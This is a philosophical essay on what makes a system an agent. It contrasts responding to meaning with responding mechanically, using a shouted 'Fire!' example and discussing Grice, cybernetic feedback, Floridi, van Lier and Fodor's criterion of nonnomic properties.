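# Criteria for agency in artificial systems: responding to meaning and responding mechanically

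## Acts, events and messages

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is something that acts, not just something that events happen to or pass through. People disagree about what separates a person leaving a room, who acts, from a stone rolling down a hill, which does not. One answer is that an agent responds to the meaning (or content) of what reaches it. The person may leave because of what somebody told her, while the stone moves because something pushed it. Meaning is what an input is about or expresses, and it can be true or false, obeyed or refused. On this view, everything else responds only to form, such as the loudness of a sound, the shape of a mark or the string of characters in a text. This answer has become harder to assess now that computer programs take in ordinary sentences and roughly carry out the requests in them.

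Suppose someone in a building shouts "Fire!" and the sound reaches six things. A window pane rattles. A sound switch, which closes a circuit whenever the noise passes a set level, lights a lamp. A keyword detector, a program that compares incoming sound with a stored pattern for one word, unlocks the doors. A dog runs. A person gets up and leaves. A language-model agent that manages the building (roughly, a text-predicting program that controls the locks and loudspeakers) opens the exits and asks where the fire is.

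If somebody had shouted "Lunch!" at the same volume, the pane would still have rattled and the lamp would still have come on, because those two responses depend only on loudness. The detector responds to the word "Fire!", whatever the speaker means by it. If an actor in a play shouts "Fire!" as his line, the detector unlocks the doors, while the person in the audience stays in her seat. Their responses also differ when the message stays the same but the word changes. The philosopher Donald Davidson, in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, quotes Jonathan Bennett on a speaker who shouts "Water!" to warn of a fire, thinking that his hearers will take the word that way. Bennett doubted that he had ever witnessed such a thing, but the case is coherent. Hearers who understood the speaker would leave, but the detector would keep the doors locked.

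People also misread events. In 1969, during a play about fire destroying a town, an actor accidentally threw a lit cigarette onto a rubber tarpaulin behind the stage. The Harvard Crimson's *Fire In Loeb Theatre Makes Reality of Play* (1969) describes smoke rising while two actors tried to stamp out the flames unnoticed and another spoke of his life in "ashes and smoke". The audience took the fire for part of the plot until they realized it was real. A window pane cannot make or correct a mistake of this kind.

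### Acts and things that merely happen

Activity alone is too weak a test of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* begins with a fire burning a log. The fire is active and the log passive, but a cat stalking a bird acts in a sense that the fire does not. *Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) gives examples of the same contrast within one person. She may raise her hand to greet someone, or her hand may rise because a magnetic pulse has stimulated her brain. Her kick may be her own doing or a reflex set off by a tap below the kneecap. She may reason her way to a solution, or it may occur to her while her mind wanders.

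Many later discussions of action start from a question Ludwig Wittgenstein posed: what remains when the fact that my arm goes up is subtracted from the fact that I raise it? On the usual reading, he was asking what must be added to a movement to make it an action. Causal theories of action answer that the movement must be caused by the person's beliefs, desires or intentions. *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* (2022) points out that an imagined interlocutor asks the question, and holds that Wittgenstein rejected it as resting on a confusion of categories. If so, it would be a mistake to look inside a person or a machine for one extra part that turns movement into action.

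Wong also separates two questions that philosophers rarely keep apart: whether a given stretch of behaviour is an exercise of a system's agency, and whether the system is an agent at all. The second question has to be answered first, since nothing that a non-agent does can count as its act. Philosophers could skip it when they wrote about healthy adults, whose status as agents nobody doubted, but they have to answer it for artificial systems.

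A person who hears someone shout "Fire!" may flinch at the noise, as she would at a slammed door, and then leave because there is a fire. She is an agent throughout, but only leaving is something she does. So a machine that on one occasion reacts only to loudness could still be an agent, and a single clever response does not make a machine an agent.

### Two senses of "mechanical"

Much of the trouble in this area comes from the word "mechanical", which has two senses. It can mean that a response has physical causes, which is true of both brains and computers. It can also mean that the form of the input fully explains the response, without reference to what the input means. People dispute whether computers are mechanical in this second sense, and whether brains are is less obvious than it seems.

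Confusing the two senses of "mechanically" can make it seem obvious, without examining any machine, that no computer responds to meaning. The argument is that computers do everything mechanically, since they are made of circuits and voltages, and that whatever responds mechanically does not respond to meaning. The premise about computers is plainly true only if "mechanically" refers to physical causes, and the premise about meaning is plainly true only if it refers to blindness to meaning. If the word refers to physical causes in both premises, the argument would also prove that brains do not respond to meaning. If it refers to blindness to meaning in both, the premise about computers assumes the conclusion.

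People can make the same mistake in favour of machines. They might argue that because brains and window panes are both mechanical, a person who leaves differs only in complexity from a pane that rattles. But two processes can both have physical causes and still need quite different explanations.

In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) explains why physical causes might seem to shut meaning out. Physical laws are supposed to describe every motion of every body completely, which seems to leave the mind nothing to do. Reasoning, however, follows rules, and applying a rule correctly to a thought depends on what the thought means, so it seems that something inside must understand the thoughts and apply the rules to them. This would be a homunculus, a little person in the head, whose own thinking would also need explaining.

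A chess computer seems to escape the difficulty. It keeps to the rules of chess and uses rules of thumb to choose among legal moves. Anyone who explains its play will cite those rules, although they are not laws of nature. Yet the machine breaks no law of physics and contains no little person. The philosopher J.-M. Kuczynski makes a similar point about logic. Engineers can build a device that outputs "P" when given "(P or Q) and not Q", so a wholly physical process can conform to the standards of reason.

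These examples establish that physical causation and rational order are compatible, but not that meaning has any causal role. Haugeland describes a computer as an automatic formal system, a kind of game that plays itself. Such a game is self-contained, in that its own tokens, positions and permitted moves affect it but outside facts, such as "whether the building is on fire", do not. The tokens may have interpretations that connect them with the world, but the rules do not depend on those interpretations. This description fits the keyword detector, but it is much less clear whether it fits the program that runs the building.

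Brains may not be exempt either. Searle (2002) reports a fairly common view that brain processes are themselves syntactical at some level of description, and that the processing of "sentences in the head" is a separate topic from their meaning. *It Is What You Think* quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske on what he called the prevailing wisdom among materialists, that some events may have both meanings and effects, but that their meaning what they do will not help to explain those effects. If that were right, the person who leaves would no more be responding to meaning than the detector is, and response to meaning could not distinguish agents from anything else.

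### Signals, messages and what a speaker means

A signal is an event that carries information about something else, whether or not anyone meant it to, as smoke does about fire. A message is a signal that a sender produces to convey something to a receiver, such as a shout of "Fire!"

*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) gives the best-known account of the difference, which separates natural from nonnatural meaning. Spots mean measles naturally, while three rings on the bell of a bus mean nonnaturally that the bus is full. It is contradictory to say that the spots meant measles but the patient did not have measles. One can consistently say, however, that the rings meant the bus was full and that the conductor had made a mistake. One can also put what the rings mean in quotation marks ("the bus is full") and attribute it to somebody. Similarly, a shout of "Fire!" can be false, whereas smoke cannot, although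 an observer can be wrong about what the smoke indicates.

Grice then rejects several accounts of nonnatural meaning. One is that a sign means whatever attitude tends, through conditioning, to lead people to use it and to arise in those who perceive it. But people who put on a tail coat tend to be going to a dance, and onlookers tend to conclude that they are, yet the coat does not mean this in the nonnatural sense. Intending to produce a belief is not enough either. Someone may plant a handkerchief near a murder so that people will suspect its owner, but the handkerchief does not mean that the owner is guilty. Nor is it enough to intend the audience to recognize that intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognize that he wants this, but the head would convince her even if she did not recognize it.

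In these cases, the audience's recognition of the intention plays no part in producing the effect. A photograph of a man behaving too familiarly with another man's wife would rouse the husband's suspicions even if he came across it by accident, but a drawing of the same scene would do so only if he thought the person who drew it was informing him of something. On Grice's account, a speaker means something by an utterance when he intends it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. A policeman can stop a driver by standing in front of the car or by waving at it, but only the wave relies on the driver's understanding of what the policeman wants.

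Strictly, this condition applies to the sender. Someone who shouts "Fire!" means that there is a fire even if, unknown to him, the shout reaches only the window pane. But the message succeeds only if the receiver recognises what the speaker is trying to do.

Grice imagines telling a person to blush at a special grunt. From then on, the person blushes whenever he recognises the grunt and the intention behind it. Grice thinks the grunt means nothing, because the intended effect has to be within the audience's control, so that recognising the intention is for the audience "a reason and not merely a cause". On this view, a message can succeed only with a receiver who could refuse to believe it or to do as it asks. Such a receiver already has most of what it takes to be an agent, so defining agents as things that respond to messages would be circular.

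The dog raises a different problem for the account. It may run because the shout sounds alarmed, without recognising any intention to inform, much as a doctor concludes from spots that a child has measles. Yet a dog that flees danger looks far more like an agent than a pane does. The language-model agent raises a problem about senders, since it also asks a question, and it is not obvious who, if anyone, means something by it. Traffic lights raise a similar problem. Grice grants that a red light means that the traffic is to stop, but he finds it unnatural to say that somebody meant this by the change of light, and settles for "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions".

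### What a language-model agent is

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, that developers have trained to predict text. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, software compares this prediction with the token that actually came next, adjusts the numbers to make that token slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

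Developers usually train such a model further to follow instructions. Wong describes how OpenAI did this for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in late 2022, with supervised learning (training on examples of good answers) and reinforcement learning with human feedback. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that receive more reward more frequent, and here people's judgements of the answers determine the reward. Wong observes that this would appear to give a system its own goals in some sense, because the algorithms learn to generate outputs in a way that is sensitive to the reward they bring. The qualification "in some sense" matters because the reward comes from the trainers, and some of the views below deny that a goal with such an origin belongs to the system.

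A language-model agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop, with tools and memory. In the building, speech-recognition software turns the shout into text and adds it to a record that also holds the model's instructions and a list of available commands. The model then writes a continuation of the record. If the continuation contains a command to open the exits, the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the record. If the continuation contains a question, the loudspeaker plays the question. The model then runs again on the longer record, which includes any reply, so its outputs change what it reads next. The keyword detector has no such loop. It unlocks the doors and then listens for the word again.

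Calling a system an agent does not establish that it is one. In their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define artificial intelligence as the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions. Wong objects that they never defend the premise that artificial systems are agents. Read literally, the definition might include the sound switch.

### Three questions and seven views

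The dispute is about whether responding to meaning differs from responding mechanically in kind or only in degree, whether it is necessary for agency, and whether it is sufficient.

Even if responding to meaning differed in kind from responding mechanically, that alone would not make it necessary for agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that beings incapable of intentional action seem to exhibit genuine agency, and Wong cites Tyler Burge's proposal that even certain single-celled organisms act, through coordinated behaviour of the whole organism. If so, there is reason to doubt that agents must understand anything. It is also doubtful that responding to meaning is sufficient for agency. A program with no goals could translate warnings faultlessly, sensitive to every shade of meaning. It would respond to meaning if any artificial system does, but it is hard to say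 what it would be trying to do.

Wong contrasts two ways of looking for evidence of agency. An architectural approach examines what internal organisation agency needs, while a behavioural approach examines whether a system's conduct makes sense only as that of an agent. The architectural approach risks ruling out designs merely because they are unfamiliar, and the behavioural approach risks finding agents everywhere, since people readily see agency even in moving geometric figures. Wong concludes that assessing artificial systems requires both.

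Seven views give competing answers. None of them makes an agent of the window pane, and they disagree about much of the rest:

- Control by information is enough for agency, as in Gregory Bateson's contrast between a stone, which moves with the energy of a kick, and a dog, which responds with energy of its own.
- Minds can respond to properties that figure in no law of nature, such as being a crumpled shirt, and simple mechanisms cannot.
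- A movement is an act only if the meaning of an inner state helps to explain why that state produces the movement.
- Computers handle symbols by their form alone, so no machine responds to meaning merely by running a program.
- Only a being that has to maintain its own existence has goals of its own, and without such goals nothing acts.
- An agent does things for reasons, considerations that count in favour of them as it takes them, and can answer for what it does.
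- An agent is whatever people can best explain and predict by ascribing to it beliefs, desires and the rationality to act on them.

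## The view that control by information is enough

On the first of the seven views, a thing acts when information about its surroundings controls how it uses energy to reach or maintain some condition. The thing need not understand anything or be alive. The view comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and computer scientists have since developed their own versions.

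### Purpose as negative feedback

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. It had to use tracking data to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as what systems do when they narrow the gap between how things are and a goal.

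*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth wrote with Wiener and Bigelow, made the idea known. It classifies behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs, whatever the object is made of. Behaviour is passive if the immediate input supplies all the energy in the output, as when somebody throws a stone, and active if the object itself supplies that energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event.

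By this definition, most machines have no purpose of their own. A clock's maker had a purpose, but the clock's movement does not tend towards any final condition. A gun can be aimed at a target, but it can also be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose, because signals from the target steer it. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls this negative feedback. The remaining error controls what the object does next and so restrains movements that would otherwise overshoot the goal. (Positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to the input and corrects nothing.) The paper suggests that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its movement on the way, so to include this case the paper requires only some signal from the goal at some time.

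The best argument for this account is that it explains failures as well as successes, and in the same terms for machines and animals. A machine that chases a moving light may turn too far, receive a stronger signal from the other side, and overcorrect in wider and wider swings until it misses. Similarly, a patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth makes wider and wider swings as the glass approaches, and spills it. The account also solves an old problem with purpose, which had seemed to require a future event to cause a present one, because it explains the torpedo's turn by the present error in its course.

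The phrase "may interpret" is a weak point because it leaves unclear whether the purpose is in the torpedo or only in the observer's interpretation, though proponents of the intentional stance see this as a strength. Rosenblueth and his co-authors concede that their definition is vague, but say that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. Someone who decides to drink selects the goal of bringing the glass to her mouth, and her muscles follow. This may be true of her, but it does not show that anything in a torpedo corresponds to selecting a goal.

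### How a governor works

In *Mind and Nature*, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1979) uses a steam engine to explain the circular causation in feedback. The engine turns a flywheel, and the flywheel spins a governor, a shaft with weighted arms that swing outwards as it turns faster. The angle of the arms sets the fuel supply. When the engine climbs a hill, the flywheel slows, the arms drop, more fuel enters the cylinder and the engine speeds up again. If the engine runs too fast, the arms rise and the fuel supply falls.

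Whether the speed settles depends on the size of the correction. Suppose, to simplify, that the hill slows the engine by 8 turns a minute and that each pass round the circuit adds k times the remaining shortfall to the speed, where k is fixed. After n passes the shortfall is 8(1 − k)ⁿ. If k is 0.5, the shortfall shrinks from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1. If k is 2.5, the engine overshoots by 12, then falls short by 18, then overshoots by 27. If somebody connects the governor the wrong way round, so that slowing down cuts the fuel, k is negative and the shortfall grows with each pass.

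Some early engines did run away or oscillate this way, and engineers complained to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell that they could not predict an engine's behavior from a drawing. According to Bateson, Maxwell found that they had not accounted for time. By the time a correction arrives, the error that prompted it has already changed. This delay is a property of the whole circuit and does not appear in the equation for any single part.

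A house thermostat controls the temperature by switching a furnace on and off. As the room cools, a strip made of two metals bends until it closes a contact and starts the furnace. As the room warms, the strip bends back and breaks the contact. This keeps the temperature close to the setting on the dial. The air in the room only bends the strip, while the furnace's fuel supplies the heat.

### The stone, the dog and the tap

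Bateson illustrated this last point about energy by contrasting a kicked stone with a kicked dog. The stone moves with the energy of the kick, while the dog responds with energy from its own metabolism, although a hard enough kick would also move the dog as it moves the stone. When information controls something, the energy for the response is available before the triggering event. The trigger may even be something that fails to happen. For example, a tax office acts when a taxpayer does not send a return, although the unsent return supplies no energy. Bateson accordingly defines information as "differences that make a difference".

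The energy criterion alone is far too generous. A tap meets it, because pumps or gravity push the water, and Bateson grants that taps, switches and relays all do what the dog does, if only in "a gross way". The sound switch in the building meets it too, because the mains, not the shout, power the lamp. The criterion may also be too strict. Rosenblueth and colleagues class a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy stays outside the bird. But a soaring bird may be hunting or heading home, and it would be odd to deny that it is doing anything merely because the wind holds it up.

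Bateson does not rest his case on energy alone. He lists six criteria which, he says, are useful only in combination:

- The system consists of interacting parts.
- Differences trigger the interaction between them.
- The system draws on energy other than that of the trigger.
- Its chains of cause and effect are circular.
- The effects are coded versions of the events that came before them.
- The processes of coding form a hierarchy, with messages about other messages.

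Strictly, these are criteria of mind. But Bateson holds that a mind in this sense is capable of purpose and choice because it can correct itself, so the criteria can also serve as a proposal about agency.

Among the later criteria, circular causation excludes the tap and the sound switch, since the lamp has no effect on how loudly anybody shouts. It includes the governor and the thermostat, but also some things that nobody calls agents. Bateson says that a seashore or a redwood forest is undoubtedly self-corrective, because a species that becomes unusually common or rare returns to its usual numbers within a few years.

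The requirement of coding excludes very little, because Bateson requires only a regular relation between a cause and a different effect within a suitably flexible system. In this sense, the bend of the metal strip is a coded version of the temperature, and the lamp is a coded version of the noise.

The requirement of messages about messages looks harder to meet. Bateson's best illustration is an experiment at the Oceanic Institute in Hawaii, whose rules barred trainers from rewarding a dolphin for behaviour they had rewarded in the previous session. For fourteen sessions she kept repeating whatever had last earned her a fish, and seemed to hit on something different by accident. In the fifteenth she performed eight conspicuous behaviours, including four that nobody had observed in her species before. Bateson argues that she had learned what kind of situation she was in, which no single reward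 could have taught her. The change in her behaviour was abrupt, although the experiment was not clean, because the trainers often broke the rules and gave her unearned fish to keep her cooperative.

This criterion also helps with the case of the actor who shouts "Fire!" on stage. The audience knows how to take the shout from the stage and the seats, but the keyword detector has no comparable information. However, an engineer could add a switch that turns the detector off during performances. This would add a level of control, but it probably wouldn't give the detector any grasp of what a play is.

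Bateson applies the idea of levels broadly. He finds several in the heating of a house, where the thermostat controls the furnace, the householder's sense of cold controls the dial, and a new way of life, such as a monk's or a soldier's, may change how much cold he tolerates. Most of these levels are in the householder. Yet Bateson also finds a change of level in the governor alone, because describing the circuit as a whole takes different terms from describing its parts. If that is enough to meet the sixth criterion, the criterion excludes no feedback device. If a system must instead learn about kinds of situation, as the dolphin did, the criterion excludes the governor, but control by information is then no longer enough, because the system must also learn.

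### Agents in computer science

Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, notes that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, and sees a genuine tension between this usage and what philosophers mean by the word. By the mid-1990s computer scientists had a "weak notion" of agency with four conditions. An agent is autonomous, running without direct human intervention and with some control over its actions and internal state. It has social ability, exchanging messages with other agents or people. It is reactive, responding in good time to changes in its environment, and proactive, taking the initiative in pursuit of goals. An ordinary background process on a computer can meet all four conditions. One kind of agent from that period, the softbot, used file-listing commands as its sensors and file-moving commands as its effectors.

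The condition about messages uses "message" in the technical sense of message-passing software, where a message is a packet of data in an agreed format. Suppose the keyword detector sends the door controller a packet whose event field contains "FIRE". The controller compares those characters with a stored list and runs the matching procedure. If a programmer replaces "FIRE" with "17" in both programs, the doors unlock as before. The packet may well mean something to the programmer, but the controller uses only its form. So receiving messages does not show that a program responds to meaning. It does not rule this out either, since the language-model agent also receives the shout itself, as an English word.

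Bateson's language calls for similar caution. He writes of a "corrective message" reaching the flywheel and puts the governor's signal into words as "it's going too fast". Those words are his own. The governor's arms carry information about speed in the way that smoke carries information about fire, without anyone sending a message.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, offer a more careful version of this view. They begin by defining an agent as a system within an environment that initiates a transformation in it, produces an effect on it or exerts power over it, and they accept that this also fits an earthquake. They then add three conditions. An agent must be interactive (a stimulus changes its state), autonomous (it can also change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). These conditions give good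 reason to exclude earthquakes and plain thermostats, which do not revise their own rules, though a thermostat that learned a household's habits would have a better claim to agency.

Whether a system meets the conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call a level of abstraction, the set of features used to describe it. Suppose somebody tells the language-model agent that there will be a play on Friday and that it should not unlock the doors for shouts from the stage. To an observer who sees only the shouts and the doors, the system has changed its rules. An engineer who also sees the text record and the numbers inside the model will find that the same rule now applies to a longer record. The machine is therefore adaptable at the observer's level of description but not at the engineer's. This is tolerable if "agent" is a label for a useful way of describing things, but it is a serious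 drawback if the question was whether the machine really does anything.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, accept a similar dependence, treating agency as a status that emerges from social interaction and can vary with the observer. They also see a danger in this, because a company that persuades the public that its models are agents may deflect blame onto them.

### Thermostats, degrees and the case against Floridi

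The obvious objection is that the view makes agents of thermostats. A thermostat has a goal in the cybernetic sense, since it corrects departures from a set temperature, but the householder chose that temperature, and it makes no difference to the thermostat whether the room is warm. (Dretske, who also wrote about thermostats, located the trouble in the designer's role.)

Defenders can reply that agency comes in degrees and that a thermostat has very little of it. Bateson comes close to this reply when he allows that one may dispute whether a simple machine with a governor controls itself, then imagines adding more loops that would carry information such as "the correction is not fast enough". He says autonomy is "a very short step" from there. The 1943 essay contains another scale, based on prediction. An amoeba follows a source without predicting where it will go, a cat runs towards where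 the mouse is about to be, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the stone and the target.

The reply shows that the view need not treat thermostats and people as equal agents, but not that its scale measures agency. More loops make for better control, but the objector doubts that better control amounts to more agency. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) also rejects a simple yes or no, and profiles a system by its goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effects on the world, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons. One can therefore hold that agency comes in degrees without accepting the cybernetic view, and a thermostat seems to have no ability to act for reasons.

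Floridi has defended the boldest form of the idea that agency needs no understanding. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that language models have separated the ability to act successfully from any need to "understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything". Part of his evidence was a model's failure to solve a riddle asking for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Such examples soon become outdated, as Floridi expected, but his conceptual claim does not depend on them. If this claim is right, responding to meaning is not necessary for agency.

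In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Maud van Lier gives two arguments against him. The first is that a model like ChatGPT does not produce meaningful text by itself. A user has to find the right prompt, judge the result and correct it. The agent is therefore the user and the model together, with the model as a subordinate part. Since the user understands what is going on, this combined agent does not lack intelligence.

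This describes a chatbot with an attentive user fairly well. It fits the program that runs the building less well, because that program opens the exits before anyone has checked its output. People wrote its instructions, but people also train guide dogs, which still act on their own. Floridi's claim was also about the system itself, and van Lier accepts that the system can generate text without understanding. The user's intelligence does not show that the system needed intelligence to do its part.

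Van Lier's second argument is stronger. If Jan and an earthquake are both agents, "agent" means no more than "cause" or "force", and adjectives such as "moral" or "intelligence-free" have to make all the distinctions. Van Lier prefers to reserve "agent" for something that things can be up to. Such an agent behaves in stable patterns but can depart from them. This argument counts against the broad definition that van Lier quotes, but much less against the three conditions, which exclude earthquakes. The proposed replacement is also hard to apply. A self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system designs experiments and a robotic platform carries them out, could count as autonomous or as highly automated, and van Lier leaves the question open for language models too. They choose words partly at random and partly in stable patterns, but it is unclear whether they can decline to answer or start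 anything unprompted.

### The verdict on the shouted warning

When someone shouts "Fire!", the window pane moves with the energy of the sound, so it is not an agent on any version of the view. The sound switch and the keyword detector pass the energy test because they release energy from elsewhere, but they fail the feedback test because neither the lamp nor the unlocked doors send anything back to correct what the device does next. The dog and the person pass both tests, since they run on their own energy and steer by what they see on the way. The language-model agent also passes both, since it opens the exits, asks where the fire is and uses the answer to decide what to do next. It would pass even if the word "fire" meant nothing to it. The thermostat on the wall does nothing when somebody shouts, but it passes too because it turns the furnace off as the room heats up.

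## Responding to properties that no law of nature mentions

If control by information is enough for agency, thermostats are agents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor looked for a criterion that would exclude them. In "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), he asked which things have inner states that represent the world, as beliefs do. The question is about minds, but it also bears on agency, because a person who leaves a building after a warning seems to act on how she takes things to be, while a thermostat doesn't seem to take things to be any way.

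Fodor explained people's behaviour by their mental representations, and critics replied that he had no principled way to limit this explanation to people. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims away from bright light. If avoiding something shows that a person represents it, then the paramecium seems to represent the light, and a thermostat the temperature. According to Silvers's account of the objection in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (1989), Fodor accepted that without a principled distinction there would be no good reason to deny representations even to paper clips.

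### Bright lights and crumpled shirts

Fodor distinguished systems by the properties they can respond to. He called a property nomic if things fall under a law of nature because they have it, and nonnomic otherwise. Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, lists some of Fodor's examples of nonnomic properties: being a crumpled shirt, being a left shoe, and being a certain distance from the Eiffel Tower. Laws of nature apply to a left shoe because of its weight or chemical composition, not because it is a left shoe.

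Not every true generalization is a law. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*, compare the generalization that all mammals have hearts with the generalization that all mammals are born before 1982. Both held for every mammal observed when the paper was written, but those observations are evidence only that the next mammal will have a heart, not that births will stop that year. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a property "projectible" if it figures in laws, so that observed cases support predictions about new ones.

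Light intensity is nomic, meaning that it figures in laws of nature, so a law can directly connect the brightness of the light to the movement of the paramecium, and explaining the movement doesn't require a representation. But there is no law that everyone who sees a crumpled shirt irons it, or even enters a particular inner state. Shirts differ in cloth and colour and can crumple in countless ways, and people sometimes mistake a crumpled shirt for a pair of trousers. Yet people do iron shirts because they are crumpled. Fodor asked how a property can affect behaviour in this way when no law connects the two.

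Fodor's solution has three stages. The shirt's physical properties act on the eyes, according to ordinary laws, and produce sensory states that carry information about those properties. The person infers from this information that the thing is a crumpled shirt. Although no law connects crumpled shirts with ironing, a law can connect *thinking* that something is a crumpled shirt with ironing it, given the person's other mental states, such as wanting to look tidy. Fodor called selective response to nonnomic properties "the great evolutionary problem that mental representation was invented to solve". Campbell turns the proposal into a criterion: an organism has representations if and only if it can respond selectively to nonnomic properties.

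A crumpled shirt doesn't mean anything, so responding to one is not responding to a message. The inner state does have meaning, because it is about shirts and can be false. But the criterion extends easily to messages. Loudness is nomic, so the sound switch needs no representation. Being a warning of fire is surely nonnomic, since people can warn each other by shouting, whispering or leaving a note, in any language, and even by shouting "Water!" by mistake. A person who leaves in all these cases is responding to something the sounds and marks have in common other than a physical property. The keyword detector is harder to place, because it seems to respond to a word but may respond only to a pattern of sound that usually goes with the word.

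### Pylyshyn's version, and why perception needs inference

Zenon Pylyshyn made a parallel claim in 1984. He argued that people respond to properties that don't figure in physical laws, such as being beautiful, being a sentence of English or being a shoe. For example, what a witness does after a road accident depends on how she sees the event rather than on its physical description. Pylyshyn added that physically identical stimuli can look quite different to people, and that physically different stimuli can look the same. Campbell treats the two claims as equivalent, with "nonprojectable" in place of "nonnomic".

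The psychologist James Gibson denied that perception involves inferring a conclusion from sensory states. He held that people directly "pick up" properties of their surroundings. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that this explains nothing unless there is some limit on what can be picked up. For example, the art historian Bernard Berenson could tell a genuine Leonardo by looking. Saying that he picked up the property of having been painted by Leonardo only restates what he could do. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that the eye detects certain properties of light and that the rest is inference.

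How much an animal must infer depends on which laws there are. Turvey, Shaw and colleagues, who defend Gibson, point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that if the light lawfully specified what an object offers an animal, such as that it is edible, the animal could perceive this directly. Edibility, like brightness, would then be perceivable without inference. So the criterion rests partly on empirical assumptions about which properties the laws of perception will turn out to cover.

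### Could the physical properties do all the work?

Campbell objects that Fodor's own account makes the property of being a crumpled shirt redundant. Suppose Fred sees a crumpled shirt and irons it. According to Fodor, the shirt's physical properties cause Fred's sensory states, which cause his conclusion, which causes the ironing. Anyone who knew all this could explain what Fred did without mentioning that the thing was a crumpled shirt.

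A defender of Fodor can reply that this explains each occasion separately but misses what the occasions have in common. Fred irons linen shirts and cotton ones, by daylight and by lamplight, and no single set of physical properties is common to all the cases. Campbell argues that this reply undermines Fodor's own position, because if shirts regularly get ironed because they are crumpled, and the regularity is lawful, then being a crumpled shirt is nomic after all. Fodor had expected scepticism of this sort and thought it "loopy" to deny that we see shirts. Campbell denies only that their being shirts is needed to explain what Fred does, not that Fred sees them.

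In another of Campbell's cases, Fred calls for help when he sees an accident, and also when he sees a Hollywood stunt that looks like one. The explanation for his call is the same both times, even though only one of the events was an accident. So whether the event was an accident doesn't explain why Fred called, though it does determine whether he was right.

This is a good objection to the claim that nonnomic properties of things help to explain behaviour. It is a weaker objection to the claim that Fred has representations, because the obvious explanation is that he took both the accident and the stunt to be accidents. Campbell allows that the two events may put Fred into the same type of inner state. He asks why anyone *must* describe that state as representing an accident, when it would have the same causes and effects if described without reference to meaning. Fodor's argument does not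 resolve this question, since it shows at most that some inner state has to connect such properties to behaviour.

### How to tell what a system responds to

Campbell also doubts that anyone could apply the criterion without assuming its result. Paramecia usually retreat from the sun, because it is usually the brightest thing around. Being the sun is presumably a nonnomic property, one that no law mentions, since another star with the same mass and radiation would have the same effects. Campbell asks why we shouldn't then say that a paramecium recognizes the sun, and that it mistakes a lamp for the sun when it flees the lamp.

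Fodor admitted that he had no strict test for such cases, but he offered three signs that a system is responding to a nonnomic property:

- It says "that's a crumpled shirt" instead of listing physical properties.
- No particular set of physical properties is necessary for the response, so the behaviour goes with crumpled shirts more closely than with any such set.
- Other organisms behave differently in the same circumstances, because they have different information.

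None of these signs suggests that the paramecium has representations. Campbell replies that they are only signs, and that nobody could check their reliability without already knowing which inner states are representations. This is a problem for using what a system says as a sign, since words are evidence of a representation only if they express one. It is less of a problem for the other two signs, because an experimenter can swap the sun for an equally bright lamp and watch what the paramecium does.

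Campbell also raises a different difficulty for experiments of this kind. Fred's calls for help correlate fairly closely with accidents, more closely with accidents or convincing stunts, and perfectly with whatever has the physical properties that make him call. Saying that the stunts fool him doesn't justify choosing "accidents", because it assumes that he represents the stunts as accidents. The signs can therefore distinguish Fred from a paramecium without establishing what Fred's state is about.

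Silvers also rejects Fodor's case, arguing that counterexamples show that the arguments for the distinction are inconclusive. Someone could still draw the distinction in the same place for a better reason, since Silvers does not claim that it is false.

### A bug that follows a light

Beckermann (1988), in *Why tropistic systems are not genuine intentional systems*, tries to do this. A tropistic system is one that moves towards or away from a stimulus, as a paramecium does. Beckermann imagines a mechanical bug with a ring of 24 light-sensitive cells on its back. If the light is 45 degrees to one side, the cell facing that way has the highest output, and the bug turns until the front cell's output is highest, then drives forward. Like Bateson's dog, it moves on its own energy.

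Beckermann denies that the ring represents anything, although it looks like a simple map because each position of the light has its own pattern of outputs. Each pattern occurs only while the light is causing it, so an explanation of what the bug does can mention the light and leave out the pattern.

If a screen hides a moving light from the bug, the bug stops. A second bug extrapolates the light's path and keeps moving as though the light were still visible. The hidden light has no effect on this bug, so only an inner state can explain where it goes. If the light had been moving in a different direction before it was hidden, the bug would go a different way, even though it receives no light in either case. Beckermann considers this enough for the inner state to count as a representation, since it tracks the world but is partly independent of it.

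He therefore thinks Fodor's requirement is too strict. Bright light is covered by laws of nature, yet the second bug still represents it. It matters whether the feature of the world actually causes the behaviour at the time, not whether it could.

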